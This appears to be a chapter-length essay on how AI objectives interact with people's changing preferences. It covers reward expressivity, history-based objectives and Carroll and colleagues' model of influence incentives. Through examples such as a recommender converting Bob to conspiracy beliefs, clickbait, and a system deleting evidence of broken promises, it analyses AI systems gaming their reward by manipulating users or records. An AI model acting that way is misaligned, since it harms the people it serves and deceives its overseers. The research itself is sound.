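| She takes the office job | Her 7, him 10, total 17 | Her 7, him 10, total 17 |

With the old categories, she prefers the office and the total is higher if she goes there. With the new ones, both rankings reverse, although the pay, the tools and the cars are the same. A campaign or a law that changes who is supposed to do which work can therefore change which outcome an objective ranks highest without producing any more goods. Akerlof and Kranton applied the model to occupational segregation and to the women's movement, which set out to stop jobs being associated with men or women.

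An optimiser that takes the categories as given will keep the woman out of the garage, partly to spare the man's feelings. Many people would say that his loss of 3 should not count at all. They would need a moral reason to exclude it, because it is as real a loss of utility as any other in the table.

The model's weakness is that an economist could explain almost any choice by supposing a suitable identity. It therefore makes predictions only if somebody identifies the categories and prescriptions independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. The model also does not settle the old argument about whether tastes ever change. The function $U_j$ is the same in both columns and only $c_j$ and $P$ differ, so an economist who believes in constant tastes can say that the woman's tastes did not change.

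### Choosing an outlook

People sometimes influence their own standards. A person may join a religious order knowing that it will change what she thinks a good life is, or listen to classical music because those who know it seem to enjoy it. In "A Theory of Chosen Preferences" (2021), Douglas Bernheim, Luca Braghieri and colleagues model people as adopting worldviews, which then determine how they judge their experiences.

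Someone who could choose any outlook at no cost might be expected to pick one in which everything is wonderful. The theory restrains her through a trait called mindset flexibility, the weight she gives to the worldview she expects to hold when she evaluates the future, as against the one she holds now. In a simplified version with a single choice, she compares possible histories $\xi$ by

$$(1-\lambda)\,u(\xi \mid \theta) + \lambda\,u(\xi \mid \theta')$$

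where $\theta$ is her present evaluative state, $\theta'$ is the one she would adopt, and $\lambda$ is her flexibility, between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is 0 she judges every future by her present standard, and when it is 1 she judges each future entirely by the standard she would have in it.

The scores in Alice's story show the difference this makes. If Alice herself could decide whether to stop worrying, staying as she is would be worth 7 to her. She scores the other history at 1 while she is worried and at 9 once she has stopped, so changing would be worth

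$$(1-\lambda)\cdot 1 + \lambda \cdot 9 = 1 + 8\lambda$$

She would choose to change if $\lambda$ were above three quarters. A very flexible Alice would have talked herself out of worrying, so an assistant that soothed her would be doing what she would have done anyway. A less flexible Alice with the same scores would resist. The assistant can't tell from the scores alone which Alice it is dealing with. Even if it could measure $\lambda$, it would learn only how she makes such decisions, and she might wish that she accepted things less easily.

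Bowles doubts that people choose many of their preferences in this way. He thinks they pick up most of them the way they pick up an accent, often without intending to. He cites William Labov's finding from Philadelphia that people get their way of speaking more from friends and rivals than from teachers or broadcasters. The two views are compatible if people choose a job, a town or a circle of friends and then absorb the standards that come with it. Choosing can also change a preference. *Constructive Alignment* reviews experiments in which people came to value an option more because they had chosen it, most often when they had no strong preference to begin with.

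### When a whole group changes its standards

A disappointed employee's reference point is her own, and her colleagues may have quite different ones, but norms and identities spread across a group. Robert Edgerton found that herders in several East African tribes valued independence more than farmers did. He also found that farmers in mainly herding tribes valued it almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes. The farmers in herding tribes had picked up this standard from their neighbours rather than from their own work.

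This matters for anyone who tries to learn what people value by surveying many of them. A large sample averages out individual moods and mistakes, but not a shift that everyone in it shares. The German survey could measure East Germans' views very precisely, but a larger one would have been no better at showing which of those views they would have held without the regime.

Shared standards also affect people who don't hold them. A norm of trustworthiness benefits everyone who deals with those who follow it, while a norm of blood revenge endangers whole families. Bowles therefore thinks that the way people acquire preferences is a public concern, and he sees no reason to expect cultural transmission to settle on the norms that serve people best. One obstacle is conformity. In his model, a trait $x$ spreads at the expense of its rival $y$ when

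$$\alpha\sigma(p-k) + (1-\alpha)(b_x - b_y) > 0$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who have trait $x$, and $k$ is the share at which conformity favours neither trait. The parameter $\sigma$ is the strength of the pull towards the more common trait, and $\alpha$ is the weight of conformity relative to the traits' average payoffs, $b_x$ and $b_y$.

Suppose that $x$ is the conviction that a good colleague answers messages in the evening, and that people who hold it are worse off by 2. Let $\alpha$ and $k$ be one half and $\sigma$ be 10. The condition then becomes $10(p - 0.5) - 2 > 0$, so the conviction spreads only if more than 70 per cent of the staff already hold it. If 40 per cent hold it, it will die out. But if the firm then pays a bonus worth 4 to those who answer, the threshold falls to 30 per cent and the conviction spreads until everyone holds it. When the firm stops the bonus, the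 threshold returns to 70 per cent, but the conviction persists because the whole staff now hold it. They go on answering messages, although each is worse off by 2, and think badly of anyone who does not.

Institutions can adapt to such changes and make them even harder to reverse. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* models a loop of this kind, in which exposure to market risks shapes people's attitudes to risk, and those attitudes help determine how markets work. Bowles gives an example from medieval Mediterranean trade. The Maghribi merchants relied on their community to punish cheats. The more individualistic Genoese could not, so they developed courts and formal contracts, which made communal trust less necessary. Either arrangement could sustain itself, but a large enough shock could move a society from one to the other.

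Lowered expectations tend to recover once a person has seen a few better outcomes. The staff in the example will not recover this way, because each of them sees colleagues who still answer in the evening. Withdrawing the bonus does not undo its effect. Once everyone is committed, the firm would have to impose a penalty of more than 3 on answering until fewer than 70 per cent still held the conviction. Only then could the old norm return by itself.

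## States and histories as the things an objective ranks

Suppose the staff of two firms answer messages every evening. One firm paid a bonus until everyone's standards changed, and the other has always hired people who like working late. Today the two firms may look exactly alike. An objective can score them differently only if it depends on how each got there.

### Three kinds of objective

An objective over final states scores a history by how it ends. If the history ends in state $s_T$ and $V$ is the score of a state, then

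$$U(\xi) = V(s_T)$$

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually relies on a sum of Markov rewards instead:

$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Summing these rewards over a history lets an objective count what happens along the way. If two patients recover fully but one spends a month in pain, an objective that scores only the final state gives both histories the same score, while a sum can subtract something for each painful day.

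An objective over whole histories can assign any number to any history. It can therefore depend on patterns spread over many steps, such as the shape of a life, which some philosophers think matters in itself.

A promise shows the difference. Ruth's dying aunt owns a piano. Ruth promises her either that it will go to cousin Tom or that it will go to the local school. The aunt dies, and Ruth gives the piano to one of them. Nobody else ever learns what she promised.

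| Ruth promises it to | Ruth gives it to | Her promise |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | Tom | Kept |
| Tom | The school | Broken |
| The school | Tom | Broken |
| The school | The school | Kept |

Tom ends up with the piano in two of these histories, but Ruth keeps her promise in only one of them. If the state lists only who is alive and who owns what, both histories end in the same state, so every final-state objective must give them the same score.

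A sum of Markov rewards does no better. Let $p_T$ and $p_S$ be the rewards for promising the piano to Tom and to the school, and let $g_T$ and $g_S$ be the rewards for giving it to them. For keeping a promise to Tom to score higher than breaking it, we need

$$p_T + g_T > p_T + g_S$$

so $g_T$ must be greater than $g_S$. For keeping a promise to the school to score higher than breaking it, $g_S$ must be greater than $g_T$. No choice of numbers satisfies both conditions. An objective over histories has no such trouble, since it can simply give 1 to the histories in which the gift matches the promise and 0 to the others.

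### Nozick and Sen

Philosophers and economists made similar distinctions long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick contrasted end-state principles of justice with historical ones. Under an end-state principle, whether a distribution is just depends only on who has what, while under a historical principle it also depends on how they came to have it. For example, if a man in prison has very little, most people would want to know whether he is there for murder before calling his share unjust.

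Nozick argued that looking at a series of distributions does not make a principle historical. A rule that gives someone more today because he had less yesterday still ignores whether anybody earned, stole or gave away what they had. A sum of rewards also ignores this if each reward depends only on who owns what, as the piano example shows.

Amartya Sen drew a related distinction in "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997). A *culmination outcome* is what a person ends up with, while a *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process, such as who made the choice. In Sen's example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it herself. She ends up in the same chair either way, so her reluctance makes sense only if she cares about the comprehensive outcome.

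Sen thought a maximiser could respect such concerns if she ranked comprehensive outcomes. Nozick disagreed, and treated rights as limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing rights violations. An objective that subtracts a point for every broken promise would have Ruth break hers whenever this led two other people to keep theirs. Counting only Ruth's own promises doesn't fully solve this, because she might break one now to avoid breaking two later. An objective over histories can still forbid this if someone designs it to rank every history in which she breaks a promise below those in which she has not yet broken any.

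### What Markov rewards cannot express

Researchers in reinforcement learning often assume that any goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this for three ways of defining a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies and as a ranking of histories. They proved that each way allows tasks that no Markov reward captures.

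One example is a robot that moves around a grid and must always go in the same direction, though any of the four directions will do. If the state is just the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. Whether the robot should go left from a given square depends on which way it goes from the other squares, and the reward for a single step cannot depend on that. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable ones optimal, for much the same reason as in Ruth's case.

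These limits also appear in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could single out each set. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets were impossible to express, and the share was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. But random sets are not a sample of what people want from a machine, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real designer would run into the problem. Some inexpressible tasks are also unimportant, because they distinguish policies that differ only in a situation that never arises.

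The same work gives an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment and any task of these three kinds, finds a suitable Markov reward or establishes that none exists. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that a Markov reward with several dimensions, which uses several rewards at once, can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

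Combining several goals creates a further problem, even when a Markov reward can express each of them separately. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a person who can either work or play at each step. Playing is worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3. She is impatient about play, so each step of delay halves its value (a *discount factor* of 0.5). She is patient about work, which keeps 0.9 of its value with each step. Adding the two together gives these totals:

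| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same options with the same scores, so she plays again. She ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

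Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose that the combined ranking obeys the usual axioms of expected utility and is indifferent wherever every separate goal is. It must then be a weighted sum of the separate values. Suppose also that today's ranking of tomorrow's options agrees with tomorrow's. If the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are fixed, looking one step ahead requires

$$w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma_\Sigma \quad\text{and}\quad w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma_\Sigma$$

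where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the discount factors of the two goals and $\gamma_\Sigma$ is that of the combination. Unless one of the weights is zero, all three factors must be equal. The result also applies to a household robot that serves a couple, one of whom is more patient than the other.

Letting the weights depend on what has already happened solves the problem. After one step, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work falls to 0.9. Working from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$. Playing once more before working is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 2.68$, so she starts working.

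Her plan is now consistent, but only because her first-day preferences determine everything she does afterwards. Pitis objects that preferences change, and that later generations should not have to carry out the wishes of earlier ones. His compromise, *historical discounting*, gradually shifts weight from past preferences to current ones. Suppose her tastes change over the first ten steps, so that she comes to value an occasional day of play. If she stays fully committed to her first plan, she plays once and works forever, which her first-day self values at 3.20. If each step keeps 90 per cent of the old weights, she plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which her first-day self values at 3.105. Letting her later self play therefore reduces the plan's value to her first-day self by about 3 per cent.

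### Putting the history into the state

These impossibility results all depend on what the state contains. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits found by Abel and colleagues apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the original state space. It also describes later work that resolved a counterexample by constructing a richer state. If the state recorded Ruth's promise, the reward for giving Tom the piano could depend on it, and a Markov reward would be enough.

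Carroll and colleagues prove that this always works. Their Theorem 2 holds that for any objective $U(\xi)$ in a setting where evaluative states can change, there is an ordinary decision problem with a single fixed reward function and exactly the same optimal policies. The proof constructs that problem. Take histories of $T$ steps, and replace each state with a record of everything so far:

$$\dot{s}_t = (s_0, \theta_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, \theta_t)$$

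Whenever the system acts, the environment adds the action and the new state and evaluative state to the record. The reward $r_t$ is zero at every step except the last, when it equals the value of the complete history:

$$r_0 = r_1 = \cdots = r_{T-2} = 0, \qquad r_{T-1} = U(\xi)$$

This reward is Markov because the current state now contains the whole past. The rewards along any history add up to $U(\xi)$, and each policy produces the same histories with the same probabilities as before. Each policy's expected score is therefore unchanged, so the same policies are optimal in both problems.

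A full record is often unnecessary. Ruth's state needs only the name of the person or school she promised the piano to, and Pitis adds only one number to the state for each goal. An objective that scores each step by the person's standard at that moment needs only the current $\theta$.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took much the same approach in their 1977 paper on tastes. A person who hears a lot of good music usually comes to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker proposed that she values music appreciation, which she produces from her listening time and accumulated experience. Listening adds to this experience, which is a kind of capital.

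Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of jazz gives a woman $K$ units of enjoyment, where $K$ is her stock of experience with jazz, and an hour of television gives her 2. At first $K$ is 1, so she watches television. After a year of concerts $K$ is 3, so she listens to jazz. The function that ranks enjoyment has not changed. She has become better at producing enjoyment from jazz, and if she had known this in advance, she might have sat through the early concerts as an investment.

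Stigler and Becker treated addiction, advertising and fashion similarly. They accepted that nobody could prove their thesis directly, but recommended it because economists who explain behaviour by changes of taste can explain anything that way. In the terms of Theorem 2, $K$ is a summary of the person's history that belongs in the state.

### Which history is better?

The reply shows that a fixed reward function can represent any objective over histories, but it doesn't show which objective a designer should choose. The proof of Theorem 2 starts from a given $U(\xi)$ and copies its values into the reward for the last step. The same construction would work for the opposite ranking.

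The analogy with the jazz listener fails for Alice, whose assistant could either soothe her health worries or keep refusing her requests for unhealthy food. Before her first concert, the jazz listener could have read full descriptions of both lives and agreed with her later self about which was better. Worried Alice and soothed Alice each know both histories and still disagree about which is better. A function $U(\xi)$ assigns one number to each history, so it cannot match both of their rankings.

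An economist could treat Alice's calm as a form of capital and use a stable function that scores refusal at 7, as worried Alice does, and soothing at 9, as soothed Alice does. That function would score each history by the standard Alice ends up with in it, which is what worried Alice objects to. Stable tastes therefore describe a person well when her earlier and later selves would agree about whole histories. If they would disagree, the economist has to side with one of them or find a compromise.

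Carroll and colleagues make a similar argument against the proposal to put $\theta$ into the state and use a single reward function. If this means scoring each step as the person would at the time, it is already one particular objective, and they show that it can reward a system for influencing people. It also ignores $\theta_{t+1}$, the standard the person holds just after the step. If the proposal doesn't specify which standard applies, it doesn't solve the problem. The notation $R_\theta$ can at least express the disagreement, including how Alice now judges a future in which someone has manipulated her and she is happy about it.

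The structure of the problem does not always determine the answer either. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. In another, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa, to exercise, which would energise her. Bob and Diana each score the intervention at −100 beforehand and 100 afterwards. Many people would side with Bob's earlier score and Diana's later one. But the states, actions, probabilities and scores are the same in both examples, so any rule that uses only these must treat them alike.

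A designer could add the information that exercise is healthy and the conspiracy theories are false, and then choose an objective that treats the cases differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is easy for simple examples, but doubt that anyone could do it by hand for a social media feed, where every choice of content may push a user towards some hobby, holiday or political party.

### What it costs to record everything

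A designer who knows the right objective still has to get its values into the system. With 10 states and 5 actions, a reward that depends on the current state and action has 50 values. There are $50^{10}$, or about $10^{17}$, possible histories of 10 steps, and an unrestricted $U(\xi)$ needs a value for each. A person who scored one history per second would need about three billion years. If each step also records one of four evaluative states, the number of histories rises to $200^{10}$, or about $10^{23}$. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

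The construction in Theorem 2 also makes learning by trial and error harder. The system gets no reward until the end, so it can't directly observe which step earned the reward. And since the record keeps growing, the system never returns to a state it has already visited in the same history.

A model that generalises from examples does not have to learn the value of every history separately. Language models already take a whole conversation as input, and the reward models used to train them can score a complete answer in its context. Generalising works to the extent that similar histories have similar values. Promises make this harder, because two long conversations may differ only in one early sentence that determines whether the ending is a betrayal.

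The record must also be accurate. In the proof, the environment keeps the record and the system cannot alter it. A real system relies on logs, documents and people's memories, which its actions may affect. If an objective penalises broken promises only when there is evidence of them in the final state, the system can avoid the penalty by keeping its promises or by deleting the evidence.

### Objectives that fit any behaviour

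An objective over histories can distinguish a kept promise from a broken one, but the same flexibility lets it fit any behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Suppose a robot only twitches, and $U(\xi)$ is 1 if every action in the history is one that the robot's policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The robot maximises $U(\xi)$ because it always scores 1. The same construction works for any policy, so calling a system a maximiser of some objective over histories rules out no behaviour.

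Shah was replying to the argument that an intelligent system must pursue goals, because it would otherwise make choices that are bad by its own standards. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, explains the gap in this argument with the example of a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap his pizza, from onion to pineapple, then to mushroom, then back to pineapple. If he cares about which pizza he ends up with, he is wasting his money, but if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, he is buying cheap entertainment. AI Impacts, a research group, gives a more ordinary example. An airline passenger pays to leave home and come back, and nobody thinks the airline has tricked her.

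The objection is strongest against attempts to infer an objective from behaviour. Alice first asked for healthy food and later for fast food. An objective over histories can fit both requests, for instance by giving a high score to lives in which she makes exactly those requests on those days. But this fit doesn't help her assistant predict what she would want next, because many other objectives fit her requests equally well and lead to different predictions.

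This objection has much less force against an objective that a designer writes down beforehand. Ruth can use a rule that gives 1 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one to decide what to do before she acts. Byrnes relies on this when he proposes an AI system that scores its plans partly by whether humans remain in control. The concept covers the whole course of a plan, whereas an objective that checked only whether humans were in control at the end would allow a system to take power from them now and return it much later. Byrnes concedes that he has not shown how a system could learn the concept reliably or what it should do in situations where the concept no longer clearly applies. A commenter on his post replied that he should write the objective down mathematically for a toy environment, which would be a fair test of whether the idea is precise enough to use.

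### Restrictions that give an objective content

Perhaps the simplest way to give an objective content is to limit how much of the past it can use. Let $m_t$ be a small memory that the environment updates at each step, and let the reward be $R(s_t, m_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. If $m_t$ records only which of two recipients Ruth named, the objective can reward keeping her promise, but it can't reward an arbitrary sequence of twitches. Such an objective is also much easier to learn. In the environment with 10 states and 5 actions, a two-valued memory raises the number of state–action combinations from 50 to 100, rather than to $10^{17}$. However, the designer must know in advance which parts of the past matter.

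Requiring the same objective to work in new situations also helps. The observer must then fix a function in advance, instead of inventing a new one after each twitch, so its predictions can turn out to be wrong. Markov rewards cannot always meet this requirement. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward function expressing it in all of them.

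Knowing how a system was trained narrows the possibilities further. If developers reward only the final result, training will tend to weed out systems that waste effort going in circles, so an observer can give little weight to the idea that the system values circling for its own sake. This inference has little support when developers also reward how a system goes about a task.

The philosopher John Broome proposed a more principled restriction in *Weighing Goods* (1991), which was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Keeping a promise and breaking it would count as different outcomes, while twitching left and twitching right normally would not. This restriction therefore keeps what Nozick and Sen wanted without admitting every conceivable preference. But it depends on a judgement about what people can reasonably care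 about, so it cannot settle disputes about that judgement.

A natural requirement for systems meant to serve people is that $U(\xi)$ depend on how people would judge what happens, so that it is built from the functions $R_\theta$. All eight candidate objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare meet this requirement. It rules out rewarding twitching that nobody cares about, but a designer can still compare Alice's two histories by the standard she starts with or the one she ends with.

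## The argument that a changing evaluator undermines a fixed objective

A designer who builds an objective from people's judgements still has to decide which judgements count. Worried Alice and soothed Alice disagree about the same two histories, and the assistant helps determine which of them will exist. The argument that this is a general problem, and not a peculiarity of Alice's story, has five premises:

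1. The objective scores histories by people's evaluations.
2. People's evaluations depend on their evaluative states.
3. The optimiser's actions alter those states.
4. Some of the evaluative states that the optimiser could bring about rank its policies differently.
5. Nothing in the model marks one of those states as authoritative.

It follows that any fixed objective either rewards the optimiser for changing the evaluator or favours one standpoint because somebody chose it.

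The objective must score each step by some evaluative state. If that state depends on what the optimiser does, the optimiser will sometimes be able to score higher by changing it. If it doesn't, somebody must have picked it in advance. Averaging over several states still requires somebody to choose the weights. Acting only when every standard agrees also involves a choice, because it makes doing nothing the default.

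The conclusion still allows a designer to write down a fixed objective. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that an ordinary reward function can represent any $U(\xi)$ once somebody has chosen it. The argument undermines only the hope that the designer could derive that choice from people's evaluations.

### A model with a changing evaluator

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *Dynamic Reward MDP*, which also has a set $\Theta$ of evaluative states and a reward function for each of them:

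$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ now covers the person as well as the world, so an action can change both. Each $R_\theta$ can score every possible step, including those that occur while the person is in a condition other than $\theta$.

Judged by one evaluative state throughout, a policy $\pi$ that runs for $H$ steps is worth

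$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \cdots + R_\theta(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H) \,\big|\, \pi\big]$$

A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher $EU_\theta$. A given $\theta$ is reachable if at least one policy has some chance of bringing it about. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable $\theta$. An ordinary MDP can't be normatively ambiguous because it has only one reward function.

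### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob, the man whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories, is the simplest example. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy content or leaves him alone. Showing it turns him into a believer or keeps him one, and leaving him alone returns him to his original outlook. He scores the two actions like this:

| Bob's evaluative state | The system leaves him alone | The system shows him the content |
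|---|---|---|
| Original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Bob originally thinks the system should never show him the content, even if he becomes a believer. As a believer, he thinks the system should always show it, even when he has stopped believing. Over three steps, the original Bob scores constant exposure at −300 and inaction at 30, while the believer scores them at 300 and −300. No policy is best by both standards, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

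Perhaps the most natural compromise is to score each step by whatever standard Bob holds at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*:

$$U_{RT}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement to maximise clicks come close to this, because each click reflects the user's condition at that moment. For Bob, the totals depend on how many steps the system takes into account:

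| Number of steps | Always leave him alone | Always show him the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The system pays for the first exposure, because the original Bob scores that step, and it gains from every exposure after that. Inaction wins over one or two steps. From three steps onwards, the best policy is to turn Bob into a believer at once and keep him that way, and no mixture of the two actions does better. (A table in the paper's appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but the main text and the arithmetic both put the change at three steps.)

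To say that a system influenced Bob, we need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with the *inaction policy*, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which never intervenes. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of evaluative states a person goes through. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

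for every policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal under it. If even one optimal policy leaves the person's development as it would have been, there is no incentive in this sense.

The definition does not require the system to aim at changing anyone. An objective might reward a system only for acting as randomly as possible. If random behaviour happens to unsettle people, that objective creates an influence incentive, even though it does not refer to anyone's preferences. Some other researchers would call this a side effect and keep the word "incentive" for cases where a system gains by changing the person. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because the person ends up changed in both cases.

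### Longer horizons

Bob's case is an instance of a more general pattern. Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues covers problems with finitely many states and actions, no randomness in how they develop, and two evaluative states, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. The person starts in $\theta$, only a particular action can move her to $\theta'$, and she can never go back. Let $\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the long run from a given starting point. If $\xi_n$ is the first $n$ steps of the resulting history, then

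$$\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{U_{RT}(\xi_n)}{n}$$

Let $s'$ be the state just after the influencing action, and let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that never take that action. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive number $\epsilon$,

$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta') - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi_0, s_0, \theta) > \epsilon$$

If a person would give higher scores on average after her standards change than she ever could without the change, real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon $H$ is long enough. A system that looks that far ahead will bring the change about.

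The proof works because changing the person may lose reward at first, but that loss stays the same size however long the system runs, while the gain grows with every further step. Bob would meet the theorem's conditions if he never recovered once he believed. His first exposure would lose the system 110 in reward compared with leaving him alone, and each later step would gain it 90. Changing him would therefore yield more total reward when $90(H - 1) > 110$, which is true once $H$ reaches 3.

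The theorem applies only to real-time reward, and its condition doesn't always hold. For example, it fails if a change leaves someone permanently harder to please. The condition also concerns only the scores people give, so it can hold whether someone has flourished or merely lowered her standards.

### Shorter horizons

An obvious response is to make the system short-sighted. A system that optimizes over only one or two steps has no incentive to convert Bob, and a system can't learn a form of influence that takes ten steps if its training horizon is shorter than that.

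But some influence earns a high score immediately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader who trusts a news feed scores a clickbait headline at 5 and an honest one at 3. After a clickbait headline, she becomes disillusioned and scores clickbait at 0 and honest news at 1. A system that considers only the next step will choose clickbait for the 5. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns at most $5 + 1 + 1 = 7$, while three honest headlines earn 9. A system that considers all three steps counts the loss from her disillusionment, so it won't start with clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

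Lengthening the horizon could then make other kinds of influence worthwhile. A recommender that no longer gains from clickbait might learn to addict people, which takes longer but brings rewards for longer. There may be no safe length in between. Carroll and colleagues construct a problem in which the system's first choice binds it for the rest of the run. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, falling by 1 each step after that. Influence is the best choice for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. In another of their constructions, the best choice for odd horizons differs from the best choice for even ones, however long the horizon gets, though they don't expect this to happen in practice.

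It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos by how long it predicted the user's whole session would last. Each choice looked like a single step, but session length also depends on what the system recommends later. If engineers keep retraining such a system on data from its latest version, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will converge on the policy that a long-horizon planner would choose. Real recommenders make prediction errors, and engineers filter and reorder their suggestions, so nobody knows how closely they approach that policy.

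### More capable optimisers

Premise 3 is that the optimiser's actions alter people's evaluative states. A weak system may alter them too little to matter much, as the Effective Altruism Forum post on recommender systems argued.

This objection gets weaker as systems improve. If a weak system can find the policies in a set $\Pi$, and a stronger one can find all of those and more, in a set $\Pi^+$, then

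$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi^+} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U(\xi)] \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U(\xi)]$$

The stronger system can score at least as high as the weaker one, and any extra score may come from better outcomes or from a judge who is easier to please. Outcomes can usually improve only so far. Once Alice's assistant has found the best meals she can afford, it can raise its score only by changing how she feels about them. A system that predicts people well also has to learn how their preferences change, because those changes affect its reward.

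Greater capability gives some protection. A stronger system can foresee that clickbait will lose the reader's trust, and it may find ways to help that a weaker one would miss. But under real-time reward, a long-term harm lowers the system's reward only if the person still minds the harm when it arrives. The disillusioned reader does mind, but Bob, once he believes, doesn't mind what happened to him, so better foresight only helps the system predict that converting him will increase its reward.

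### The same numbers and a different verdict

Diana's AI trainer can nudge her off the sofa to exercise, and her scores for being left alone and being nudged match those in Bob's table. A nudge energises her, and leaving her alone makes her tired again. When she is energised, she wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even at times when she will be tired and will not want it.

Suppose one system serves both Bob and Diana, and its model contains only these actions, transitions and scores. Over three or more steps, the system will convert Bob and nudge Diana if it maximizes real-time reward. It will leave both alone if its objective uses the standard each of them starts with. No objective defined on this model will lead it to nudge Diana without converting Bob, and this is the main support for premise 5.

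The example depends on the verdict that Diana should get her nudges, which is less certain than the verdict on Bob. She may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone. Carroll and colleagues themselves rate leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess.

The case would be stronger if Diana had hired the trainer and told it to ignore her excuses. A critic would reply that her instruction belongs in the model, and that her model would then differ from Bob's. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on models that leave out such facts. But adding a fact to a model does not determine how much weight the system should give it. Alice also told her assistant to ignore her later requests, and the difficulty is that the assistant has both that instruction and the later requests.

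### Do people's standards really disagree?

A critic of premise 4 could say that Bob's preferences never changed, because he wants to know the truth in both conditions and exposure to the content only gave him false beliefs about what is true. If we scored every step as Bob would with correct beliefs, his scores in the two conditions might agree.

Carroll and colleagues largely accept this. But existing methods can't cleanly separate beliefs from wants, so the reward functions that a real system learns will differ even where the person's deepest preferences do not. Scoring by correct beliefs is also a choice of standard, though one that is easy to defend. The designer makes that choice because truth matters, and it doesn't follow from Bob's scores.

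Developers need to know why a person's judgement changed to decide how to use her answers in training, but the answers alone may not show the reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that a later answer should count if it reflects a better-formed view, but that a system might ignore it if the person had stopped considering all the information in front of her. Developers could give some answers more weight than others when a person's view has legitimately changed, and could use methods that tolerate random error when it has merely wavered.

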